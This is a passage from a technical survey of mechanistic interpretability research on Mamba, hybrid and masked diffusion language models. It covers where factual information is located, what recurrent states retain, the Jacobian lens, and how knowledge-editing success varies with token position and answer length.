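This sequence resembles what Geva and colleagues found in GPT models, but the intervention is much less precise. It affects all later tokens, so it also changes the states between the blocked token and the end of the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make strong claims about the final position for this reason. The replacement also alters what the layer computes at the blocked token itself. The drop around layer 20 may therefore come from disrupting the build-up of the last subject token's own state, rather than from stopping information from leaving it.

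### Mamba Knockout

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), Endy, Grosbard and colleagues blocked the flow of information between chosen tokens. They wrote each layer's recurrence as a matrix whose entries give one token's contribution to another, then set the chosen entries to zero in nine neighbouring layers. They tested Mamba-1, its successor Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 on 672 CounterFact facts that all the models completed correctly.

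Blocking the route from the subject to the final position in the later-middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the answer in every model. This supports the earlier result with an intervention that leaves the other tokens' access to the subject intact.

The method leaves the convolution untouched, so information can still leak through it. The leak probably matters less here because Endy and colleagues blocked all the subject's tokens at once. Within a layer, the convolution can then carry information about the subject only into the few tokens just after it. A large drop still shows that the blocked route matters, but a small one would be ambiguous. The main experiment also treats the subject as a group, so it gives little evidence about whether the subject's last token is special.

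The two studies seem to disagree about which layers use the relation tokens, those outside the subject. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that these tokens mattered in early-to-middle layers, whereas Endy and colleagues found that the Mamba models needed them mainly in later layers. The difference may come from what each study blocked. Sen Sharma and colleagues cut relation tokens off from all later tokens, which stops them from combining with one another, possibly the early step. Endy and colleagues cut them off only from the final position, so they could still combine. In the same test, GPT-2 depended on the relation most strongly in very early layers. Unlike the Mamba models, it also depended heavily on the first token of the prompt.

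In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the final token's contribution to itself in the last layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues call this surprising and leave it for future work. The intervention may be disturbing the late layers in ways unrelated to the movement of facts, which is a reason for caution about the method.

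They also separated the parts of the recurrent state by how quickly they lose their content. A part that keeps 90 per cent of its content at each token still has about 35 per cent after ten tokens, while one that keeps half has about 0.1 per cent. Blocking the subject only in the slowest-decaying third did almost as much damage as blocking it everywhere, while blocking it only in the fastest-decaying third did little or nothing. Recall thus depends on the parts of the state that can retain a name across the sentence.

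### Names stored one position late

The convolution also affects where information enters the recurrent state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters on a three-name version of the indirect-object task. One prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren" and ends just before naming the person to whom Lauren and Isaac give a necklace, so the model should answer "Lucas". The model was right about 96 per cent of the time on this task.

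Patching each layer and position separately restricted the experiment to the three templates that put the names at the same token positions. The largest effects were at layers 0 and 39.

To find where information moves between tokens, they corrupted the input to every layer's convolution. They then restored layers one at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 was always chosen first. Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every resulting set of restored layers, while layer 0 was absent from 82 per cent of them. Layer 0 therefore seems mostly to process each token separately rather than moving information between tokens.

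Inside layer 39, information about each name entered the recurrent state one token late, at the comma for "Isaac" and at "and" for "Lucas". Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have caused this shift. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's inputs from the current and previous tokens separately. The important input at "and" came from the previous token, so layer 39's convolution causes the shift.

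They then used the shifted positions to change the answer. For each name, they averaged the vectors that entered the recurrence one token after it. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the output to the intended name more than 95 per cent of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, which could mean that layer 39 stores no order for those names, or that later components correct for a wrong order. These averages worked much less well at the fourth and fifth positions, where the names appear for the second time.

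Layer 39 wrote its useful output almost entirely at the final position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested this in a reduced circuit with 85.2 per cent accuracy. When they removed layer 39's connections from all other positions, accuracy fell only to 83.8 per cent. A map of this layer's outputs would therefore highlight the end of the prompt, and a map of the inputs to its memory would highlight the tokens after the names, but neither would highlight the names themselves.

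In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found the same delay on another task, in which a 130-million-parameter Mamba predicted "B" after a pattern such as "A B … A". The convolution in layer 17 combined A and B at the token *after* B, and the recurrent state carried the pair forward from there. They do not know why this happens one token late, since the model could write the information at B.

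Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, compared small models trained from scratch to look up pairs. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", a model should answer "3". The researchers corrupted the earlier "C" and restored the input to the second layer at different positions. These are the results for the largest models, as the average probability of the correct answer:

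| | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Corrupted | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Restored at the value, "3" | 100.0% | 5.4% |
| Restored at the final "C" | 4.3% | 90.3% |

The transformer stored the key-value pair at the value's position and looked it up in the second layer, whereas Mamba brought the answer to the end of the prompt in its first layer. Arora and colleagues patched inside that layer and found that most of the successful Mamba models had moved information about "C" to the next key, "F", again one token past the value. Models without the convolution failed the task altogether.

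### Whether reading order explains the early site

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the early site comes from processing text from left to right, whatever the architecture. The model may not have enough information to identify the subject until the end of its name, and everything that follows may depend on which entity it is. The end of the name is therefore a natural place to recall facts, and the researchers expect other autoregressive models to recall them there too.

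Exceptions in the original GPT-2 study, such as "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", fit a slightly different version of this idea, in which the best place for recall is the first token at which the subject is clear. This is often, but not always, the subject's last token.

Reading order alone does not determine the position. The transformer and Mamba in the lookup experiment both read from left to right, but restoring the same layer input worked at a different token in each model. A small change in architecture could also move the location. On a harder task where related items need not be adjacent, Arora and colleagues found that Mamba without its convolution stored the association at the value, as transformers do. These were tiny models looking up arbitrary pairs, so the result limits the general argument more than it weakens the finding about facts.

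The early site also doesn't seem to require left-to-right processing, since *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found it in models that attend in both directions. Left-to-right processing may still explain why autoregressive models develop it.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Many newer models combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Recent patching studies of these hybrids test whether the models find information in the prompt by its position. They do not test facts learned in training, so they do not replicate the early-site finding.

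Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used two-step questions. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to identify Alice before it can locate the ball. They copied the state at the final token from one story into another, choosing the stories so that three explanations predicted different answers.

| What the copied state carries | Predicted answer in the new story |
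|---|---|
| The finished answer from the old story | Office |
| The key, "Alice" | Garden, where Alice now is |
| A pointer to row 14 of the list of facts | Kitchen, which is now in row 14 |

A fourth place, the hall, served as a baseline. In the hybrid models Nemotron-H and Granite-H, the key had the strongest effect just before the last attention layer. Its effect there was reliably stronger than the row pointer's, though the pointer also had some effect. After that layer, the copied state favoured the old story's answer. Recurrent layers carried the key forward, and attention layers used it to find the place. In Nemotron-H, four attention layers accounted for 95 per cent of this conversion from key to place.

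Kale and colleagues then replaced the recurrent memories after the last attention layer, where the model can no longer use attention, with memories from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped locations. In four of seven hybrids, the answer shifted towards Alice's new location. In Nemotron-H, the odds of the new location against the old one rose by a factor of 2.7, though this did not usually change the model's first choice. The other three hybrids did not show this effect, and neither architecture nor training data explained the difference. One model that showed the effect was a compressed version of one that did not.

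To separate the effect of the key from that of its row in this memory, they rearranged the facts so that Alice's new place was in a different row. The answer followed Alice's name, with her new place rising relative to the place in her former row by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H and 1.4 in Granite-4.0-H-Small. These layers therefore look up a fact mainly by the name attached to it, even though the model wrote that fact into memory at a particular token.

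In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found a stricter division between attention and recurrence in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. When they kept only the information stored for attention, the models retained 64 to 98 per cent of their accuracy at retrieving exact details. When they kept only the recurrent state, accuracy fell to zero. The language of the answer, however, depended on the recurrent state. Keeping only that state preserved the right language 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when they kept only the attention information. When they combined attention information from one context with the recurrent state from another, the answer took its content from the first and its language from the second. This is compatible with the smaller effect in Nemotron-H, where the recurrent memory changed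 the odds of an answer but rarely determined which answer the model gave.

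## What the recurrent state keeps from earlier positions

Sen Sharma and colleagues' maps of Mamba leave out its recurrent state. Suppose a layer writes a fact into that state at token 5 and reads it at token 12. The residual stream at tokens 6 to 11 need not contain the fact, so patching the stream there may have no effect even though the model uses the fact later.

A transformer's map can have the same gap, but the fact remains available at token 5, where the map shows it. In Mamba, the recurrent state has to carry the fact to token 12.

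### A weighted sum over earlier tokens

Applying the recurrence repeatedly, from an empty starting state, turns the state at token $t$ into a sum over all tokens so far:

$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(\prod_{r=k+1}^{t} A_r\right) B_k x_k$$

Token $k$ adds $B_k x_k$ to the state, and each later token $r$ scales that contribution by $A_r$. How much of the contribution remains therefore depends partly on the text that follows token $k$.

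A researcher who records every $A$, $B$ and $x$ during a run can compute each term exactly, but the model keeps only their sum. For example, if every quantity is a single number, with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$, the input pairs (4, 2), (8, 0) and (0, 4) all produce a state of 4, so the layer's inputs can't be determined from that state alone.

Real states contain many numbers, so different tokens can write in different directions and interfere less. But the state has a fixed size, and once a text has more contributions than the state has independent directions, some must overlap. Even if we could separate the contributions perfectly, we would recover only what the layer wrote at each position. That depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one, because $x_k$ already includes information from them.

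### A hash table without positions

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues worked out how small trained models handle this overlap in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026). They gave the models lists of key-value pairs, such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", and then asked for the value that followed a given key. A one-layer Mamba solved the task with 16 pairs, even without its gate, its activation function or any decay of the state. Without the convolution, which lets a key and its value enter the memory together, accuracy fell to 6 per cent, about the same as guessing among the 16 values.

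With no decay, the useful part of the state is a sum of products, one for each pair:

$$H = \sum_n v_n k_n^\top, \qquad Hq = \sum_n v_n\,(k_n^\top q)$$

$k_n$ and $v_n$ are the vectors for a key and its value, and $q$ is the vector for the key in the question. Suppose the vectors for A and B have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1. A question about A then returns the vector for 6 plus 0.1 times the vector for 3, and the model can still pick 6. Each further pair adds a little more interference.

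Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that turns keys into short codes and uses the codes to find values. Every pair affects all the entries of the state, which looks random when inspected directly. To read it, they projected it back onto the vocabulary. In their simplest version of the circuit, this is

$$H'' = E^\top H\tilde{E}$$

where $E$ and $\tilde{E}$ are the matrices that compress values and keys. For trained models, they used the equivalent combination of learned weights. The result has a row for every possible value and a column for every possible key, and it approximately matched the list of pairs in the prompt.

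They also derived a formula for how often recall succeeds:

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the state size per channel, $D$ the embedding size, $N_f$ the number of pairs, $V$ the vocabulary size and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The parameter $a$ is about 1.25 when the prompt asks for several keys. For $N = 16$, $D = 64$ and $V = 1{,}024$, the formula predicts 95 per cent accuracy with 16 pairs and 32 per cent with 64. Simplified models followed the predicted curve closely, and full one-layer Mambas did too after the researchers adjusted $a$.

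The sum has no label for position, so without decay, listing the same pairs in a different order gives the same table. Koren and colleagues also repeated each key with different values and tested recall of the most recent value. A single layer did no better than choosing at random among that key's values, because every occurrence of the key wrote to the same slot. Two layers could solve the task by writing only the difference between the new value and the old one.

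In this model, then, an item's address in memory is its key. This fits the Nemotron-H result, where the recurrent memory retrieved a place mainly by the person's name rather than by its row in the list. Ordinary Mamba models do have decay, which gives later tokens more weight and so preserves some information about order. Koren and colleagues read out the table only in small models trained on this task. In pretrained Mamba-2 models they measured only accuracy, which also fell as the number of pairs grew.

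### Which tokens can be recovered

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tried to reconstruct whole passages of ordinary text from a Mamba model's final memory. They ran each passage through a frozen Mamba, then passed its last recurrent state and the contents of its convolution to a second Mamba that they had trained to reproduce the passage.

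With the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap between original and reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. The reconstructions omitted numbers most often. In 256-token news passages, they left out 50.8 per cent of numbers and 35.8 per cent of the tokens in organisations' names. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, these figures fell to 22.7 and 12.3 per cent. The models may omit numbers more often partly because each one is rare in the training data.

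In a test that bears more directly on position, Hossain and colleagues repeated one random token between 4 and 256 times. The second model named the right token more than 90 per cent of the time, but it consistently wrote the right number of copies only when there were four. With longer sequences, it kept writing until it reached the 300-token limit. The state seems to preserve which token occurred better than how many positions it filled, although the second model may just not have learned when to stop.

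Hossain and colleagues report contradictory results for early and late tokens. They write that the reconstructions omitted tokens at the beginning up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to the caption of the figure they cite, later positions have more errors. A model that generates text from left to right carries its mistakes forward, which could cause errors at the end even if the state had kept those tokens well.

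A reconstruction might fail because of the method used to read the state, even if the state holds the information. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, found that the raw final states of Mamba-130M pointed in almost the same direction for unrelated sentences, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. A small classifier trained on those states to detect ungrammatical sentences put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. The same kind of classifier did better with the model's token outputs, so the model had not lost all the relevant information. Wagh and Singh had also averaged each state over one of its two dimensions, which would blend the values stored under different keys in a key-value table like the one above.

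### The Jacobian lens

A more direct way to read a state is to translate it into words. Geva and colleagues did this with the logit lens, which sends the state straight to the output layer and skips the changes that later layers would normally make to it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes account of those changes. They measured how a small change to the residual stream at one position would change the final-layer vectors there and at later positions. They then averaged the results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

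$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompts}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(\text{final})}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right]$$

A matrix of such derivatives is called a Jacobian. To read a state, the lens multiplies it by $J_l$ and applies the usual output layer, which gives a ranked list of words. If raising one coordinate by 1 raises the score for "Paris" by 0.8 in half of all contexts and by 0.2 in the rest, the average is 0.5, so a value of 2 in that coordinate adds 1 to the lens's score, leaving normalisation aside. The averaging is meant to capture what a state generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one prompt.

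Each layer has one such matrix, shared by all positions. If "Seattle" is first in the list at token 9, the state there tends to make the model output "Seattle". The lens does not show which earlier token supplied that information, and it covers only single-token words.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the lens to Mamba's recurrent state:

$$J_l^{s} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;\text{prompts}}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial s_t^{(l)}}\sum_{t'} h_{t'}^{(\text{final})}\right]$$

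A change to the state can affect the output through what the layer reads at the current position and through the later states that inherit the change. Wang and Reid's main state lens counts both routes, while a control version leaves out the later states of the same layer. Because the residual and state lenses both translate into the final layer's coordinates, Wang and Reid could also add the two readings.

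### Finding the intermediate step

Wang and Reid tested Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters), Mamba-2 (2.7 billion) and the SISO and MIMO versions of Mamba-3 (1.5 billion). For comparison, they included the transformer Pythia-2.8b and the hybrid model Nemotron-3.5.

The prompts came from six families: multi-step questions, multilingual mapping, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, word association and typo correction. Each had at least one known intermediate concept, and Wang and Reid recorded the concept's best rank across all layers in the lens's word list. They turned the ranks into a score from 0 to 1 that measures whether the lens finds the concept, not whether the model answers correctly. A concept that always comes first scores 1, one that always comes tenth scores about 0.5, and one that never reaches the top 100 scores 0.

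These are the scores for Mamba-2:

| Task family | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

For the last column, Wang and Reid scaled the two readings to the same length before adding them. A plain sum beat the residual stream alone on all six families in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, and on five in both versions of Mamba-3.

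However, improving on the residual stream alone is a fairly weak test. When Wang and Reid shuffled the coordinates of Mamba-2's state, adding it still improved on the residual stream in four of the six families. The real state did better than the shuffled one in all six, with 0.807 against 0.515 on order of operations, for example, but only 0.114 against 0.092 on poetry.

A high score for the state also doesn't always mean the state kept information from an earlier position. The large gain on typo correction depended on reading the state just after the current token had updated it. Wang and Reid explain that this token itself writes the correction into the state.

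### Seattle and the word lists

Better evidence of memory comes from following a concept through the prompt. Wang and Reid gave Mamba-2 the text "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", and the model correctly completed it with "Canada". Using the lens, they found "Seattle", a word that does not appear in the prompt, at the end of "Needle" in both the residual stream and the recurrent state.

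At layer 28, "Seattle" then stayed first in the state's list until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the final token. A map of the residual stream would therefore miss "Seattle" in the middle of the sentence, while a map of the state would show it at every token from "Needle" onwards. Those appearances need not be separate copies, since a single write to the state could produce them all.

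Some concepts behaved differently. In a question about which month's birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the state's top 100. Wang and Reid chose both prompts as illustrations, so the prompts can't be used to estimate how often either pattern occurs.

For a broader test, they gave the models lists of 80 words, counted how many of the words read so far were in the lens's top five at any layer, and averaged the counts over the last quarter of each list. The average for the state was 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 SISO and 3.1 in Nemotron-3.5, compared with 2.1 for Pythia's residual stream. A second method, which expresses the state as a combination of up to 25 words, found 18.7 in Mamba-1 and 18.6 in Mamba-2.

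These numbers depend on which layers are read, so they don't estimate total memory. When Wang and Reid read only some of Mamba-1's layers, the count was 0.3 instead of 7.5. They also saved how many words were recovered at each point but not which ones, so the test can't show whether the state keeps mostly recent words or also keeps some from the beginning of the list.

### Editing what the lens reads

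To find out whether the models use these concepts, Wang and Reid replaced one with another. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lens directions for the old and new words, each with length 1, and let $x$ be the state. The edited state is

$$x' = x + |x^\top a|\,(b - a)$$

The absolute value ensures that the edit always pushes the state towards the new word. An earlier method from Gurnee and colleagues swaps the state's coordinates along the two directions, which can weaken the new word instead. For example, if the new word is "Brazil" and the state contains 1 unit of "Canada" and 3 of "Brazil", the swap reduces "Brazil" to 1.

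Wang and Reid made their edits at every prompt position, across roughly the middle half of the layers. In one task, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country, and the edit succeeded if the new word entered the model's top five predictions. In another, the edited concept was an unstated step in a two-step question. For example, if a question asks for Einstein's first name without naming him, replacing Einstein with Newton should produce "Isaac".

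| Model | New word in top five | Two-step question: requested answer | Two-step question: new concept itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 426 of 446 | 4 of 90 | 55 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 333 of 335 | 6 of 90 | 37 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 677 of 728 | 0 of 90 | 74 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 621 of 621 | 1 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
| Pythia | 298 of 399 | 2 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

The edits changed both the residual stream and the recurrent state, except in Pythia, which has no recurrent state. On the category task they worked much better than swapping coordinates, which succeeded in 114 of 335 cases in Mamba-2. This comparison does not control for the size of the change, which differs between the two methods. Editing the recurrent state alone also worked in 258 of the 335 cases, while random edits of the same size never did.

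On the two-step questions, the models often output "Newton" instead of "Isaac". The edits made the models likely to output a concept without making them use it as a step towards the answer. This is partly because the unedited models answered only 19 to 49 of the 90 original questions correctly. But even on the 27 questions that Mamba-3 had originally answered correctly, it output the new concept itself 23 times.

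Editing only Mamba-3's recurrent state produced the requested answer for 16 of 90 questions, including one where the model already gave that answer before the edit. Editing both the state and the residual stream never produced the requested answer. In one question about an elephant's nose, changing the elephant to a snake in the state alone produced "tongue", as intended, while changing it in both places produced "snake".

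The residual edit may cause most of this interference, since on its own it made Mamba-3 output the new concept in 63 cases and the requested answer in none. The result also depends on the absolute value in the edit's formula. Without it, editing both places gave 14 requested answers, slightly more than the 12 from editing the state alone. Wang and Reid do not claim to know the mechanism.

### Single positions and the gates that write them

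None of these edits can show which token position matters, because they change every position at once. Edits to the state also build up, because the layer carries each edited state forward and the next token's edit changes it again. A test of one position would edit the state only at the end of "Needle", or only at "border", and compare the answers. Both edits might work, since the later state keeps much of the earlier one.

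Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, did intervene at particular positions, although they changed what controls the memory rather than the memory itself. At each token, Mamba computes a gate, $\Delta_t$, which sets both how strongly the token writes and how much of the old state survives. This is separate from the gate on the layer's output. In simplified form,

$$A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad B_t' = \Delta_t B_t$$

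The fixed $A$ is negative, so a larger $\Delta_t$ erases more of the old state and writes more of the current token. With $A = -1$, the model keeps about 90 per cent of the old state when $\Delta_t = 0.1$ and about 14 per cent when $\Delta_t = 2$.

Yarden and colleagues gave two Mamba-2 models (7.3 and 8 billion parameters) a name to look for, then a long list of names and phone numbers. Accuracy fell as the list grew, even though knowing the name in advance should let a model ignore the other entries. Putting a marker word in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists.

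They then ran the list without the marker and patched in the gates from the marked version, only at the roughly ten tokens of the right phone number. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked list. Patching gates from the unmarked version into the marked one lowered accuracy to the level of the unmarked list. Increasing the gates at those tokens brought accuracy close to 100 per cent, and reducing them could bring it close to zero.

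A token's position can matter a great deal when the model writes the token into its recurrent state, but afterwards the information is no longer confined to that position. In a version of the task with professions instead of phone numbers, probes could identify the right profession from the recurrent state while the model was reading later entries.

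## Positions and denoising steps in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models have a separate state for every token position, as ordinary transformers do, so researchers can make the same layer-by-position maps. However, they recompute every state at each denoising step, and a state can depend on later tokens, so "layer 5 at the last subject token" no longer identifies a single vector.

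### How masked diffusion generates text

Most of the diffusion models that researchers have traced use masked diffusion. In training, each text gets a random masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1. Every token then has a probability $t$ of turning into a mask token, a placeholder that is the same wherever it appears, and the model learns to predict the originals:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

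Here $\tilde{x}$ is the partly masked text. Because of the factor $1/t$, a masked token counts ten times as much when the masking rate is 10 per cent as when it is 100 per cent. BERT, an earlier language model, was also trained to fill in blanks. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that randomising the masking rate turns this training method into a way of generating text.

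To answer a prompt, the model works through a series of denoising steps.

1. It receives the prompt followed by a block of masks.
2. It predicts a token for every mask at once, using the text on both sides.
3. It keeps some of the predictions, usually the most confident ones, and leaves the other slots masked.
4. It runs again on the updated text, until no masks remain.

Suppose the prompt is "Lionel Messi plays for", followed by two masks. In the first step, the model might give "Inter" a probability of 0.6 in the first slot and "Miami" 0.8 in the second, and keep only "Miami", the more probable token. In the second step, it reads the prompt, one mask and "Miami", and fills in "Inter", so it generates the last word of the answer first. A model can also reveal several tokens in one step, which is faster but tends to give worse text.

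*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) notes that in the standard procedure, a token stays fixed once the model has revealed it. Models reveal tokens in different orders. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaDA-8B fills in blocks of text one at a time from left to right, in any order within a block, while Dream-7B may reveal a token anywhere.

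### Why a site needs a layer, a position and a step

In an autoregressive model, the state at the end of "Messi" depends only on the text up to that point. Masked diffusion models have no causal mask, so the same state depends on the whole input at the current step $s$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = f(x_1, \dots, x_i) \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad h_i^{(l,s)} = f(x_1^{(s)}, \dots, x_N^{(s)})$$

In a diffusion language model, noise on the subject also changes the states of the words before it, so researchers can no longer leave those positions out of a patching experiment on the grounds that they are identical in both runs.

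The state at the subject can also depend on the masks at the end of the prompt. In real models, masks carry information besides their location, although *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025) assumes they don't in order to simplify its theoretical analysis. In *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025), Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions whose rule the models had to infer from examples, such as picking the adjective out of three words. The answer always belonged in the first mask, and the researchers varied how many masks followed it.

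Extra masks lowered accuracy by up to 23 percentage points in the base version of LLaDA and 27 in the version trained to follow instructions. Repeated full stops in place of the masks lowered it by only 3 and 10 points. Dream lost 6 and 8 points with about 20 extra masks. The models made these predictions in a single step, so the masks affected accuracy before any had been filled in. LLaDA recovered the lost accuracy when Piskorz and colleagues had it fill in the masks over 40 steps.

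The denoising steps also multiply the number of sites. With a 12-token prompt and eight masks, a 32-layer diffusion model that reveals one token per step has 20 positions × 32 layers × 8 steps = 5,120 sites. An autoregressive model of the same depth has 12 × 32 = 384 sites on the prompt.

A patch in one denoising step may not affect the next. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard sampling passes only the updated tokens to the next step and discards the hidden states. If a patch raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.1 to 0.4 but the model still reveals "Rome" in that slot, the next step starts from the same input as it would have without the patch. The effect would be measurable in the probabilities at the patched step but not in the final text.

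Like token positions, denoising steps need to be matched between the clean and corrupted runs. The clean run may fill in the second slot first, while the corrupted run starts with the first slot. At step 2, the two runs would have masks in different places, so a patch between them would mix the effect of the fact with the effect of the order in which the slots were filled.

### Tracing facts in LLaDA and Dream

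Park and Jo avoided most of these difficulties by tracing only the first step, when the whole answer is still masked. Their paper, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compares LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model of the same depth and about the same size. It also compares Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model whose weights Dream started from.

They started with the 1,209 facts from the original GPT-2 XL experiment and kept, for each model, those it answered correctly with a single token. They appended eight masks to each prompt and read the probability of the answer at the first mask. Eight masks are closer to what the model receives when it generates text, although one would have been enough to hold the answer. As in the original experiment, they added noise to the subject's embeddings, then restored clean states one site at a time, or the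 MLP and attention outputs in windows of ten layers.

Both diffusion models had the early site at the last subject token, in the early-to-middle layers, where MLPs produced most of the effect. They also had the late site at the answer position, where attention dominated. Two other methods gave layer rankings that correlated with the ranking from tracing at 0.90 to 0.98. One estimated each MLP's contribution from gradients, and the other switched off ten MLP layers at a time.

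The peaks were much lower than in the autoregressive models. Tracing tends to give higher peaks for facts a model is confident about, so Park and Jo compared only facts with similar clean probabilities. The table shows the peak normalised effect (%) at the last subject token for three of their nine probability ranges.

| Probability of the answer in the clean run | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
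|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76 | 19 | 66 | 41 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

In every range, the diffusion model's peak was lower than its autoregressive counterpart's. Park and Jo conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread across more layers and positions.

A low peak at one site could also have other explanations. If the answer needs clean states at two positions together, restoring either one alone recovers little, even when few positions are involved. Bidirectional attention could also let the other noisy subject tokens disturb a restored state in later layers, whereas a causal mask blocks any influence from tokens that come after it. Restoring the whole subject at once, then the subject and the relation together, would help separate these cases.

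Matching by confidence also doesn't ensure that the models reached their answers the same way. Saynova and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, confident answers that rest on a shortcut produce no peak at the last subject token. If LLaDA relies on shortcuts more often than Llama 3 does, its average peak would be lower even if the two models recall facts identically.

### Editing at different token positions

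To test whether the early site is also a good place to edit, Park and Jo adapted MEMIT, which edits many facts at once. They gave the model one mask for each token of the new answer and searched for a change at the last subject token that made the model predict all the answer tokens together. They also read the key, the vector that identifies the subject, from this masked input. In an autoregressive model, adding answer slots would not change the key, but here the masks can alter it.

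In LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the last subject token, still worked well at the first, and became much less effective after the subject. The same test on three more diffusion models gave these success rates, where success means that the edited model generates the new answer:

| Model | First subject token | Last subject token | Token after the subject | Answer mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
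| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| DiffuLLaMA | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| DiffuGPT-m | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

DiffuGPT-m, a small model built from GPT-2 Medium, is an exception. Its largest tracing effect was at the *first* subject token, but edits there succeeded much less often than edits at the last one. Hase and colleagues had found that tracing does not predict the best layer to edit, and this result suggests that it doesn't always predict the best position either. Still, the early effect was at the subject in all five diffusion models.

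Most edits also worked when the number of masks changed. Park and Jo made each edit with as many masks as the new answer had tokens, then tested it with 8, 16 and 32 masks, using one denoising step per mask. Edit success fell from 0.91 to 0.82–0.86 in LLaDA and from 0.97 to 0.93–0.95 in Dream. The extra masks may well change the state at the last subject token, but not enough to make most edits fail.

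### Why edits fail on longer answers

Nearly all CounterFact answers are a single token long, so the model never has to predict one part of the answer after revealing another. Park and Jo therefore turned to KAMEL, a dataset of facts from Wikidata with longer answers, and edited 200 facts at each length. Both models in a pair received the same facts. These are the success rates:

| Model | One-token answer | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
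|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| LLaDA | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Dream | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

When an edit failed, the output often contained part of the intended answer. After an edit meant to make LLaDA answer "trance", which is two tokens, the model might write "dance" or "trit".

Park and Jo suspected that the edits worked only on the input they were optimised for, in which every answer slot was masked. To test this in LLaDA, they selected edits for which the model's top prediction was correct in every slot of that input. They then filled the first slot with the correct token and ran the model again. At least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33.1 per cent of two-token answers, 35.1 per cent of three-token answers and 53.4 per cent of four-token answers. Because Park and Jo supplied the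 correct token, an earlier mistake by the model can't explain these errors.

With two correct tokens revealed, the model still made errors in about 19 per cent of both three-token and four-token answers. The rate was this low partly because the model had fewer tokens left to fill in, but the extra visible token also seems to help it complete the answer. When only one token was left to fill in, the error rate was 33.1 per cent for two-token answers, with one token revealed, and 19.5 per cent for three-token answers, with two revealed.

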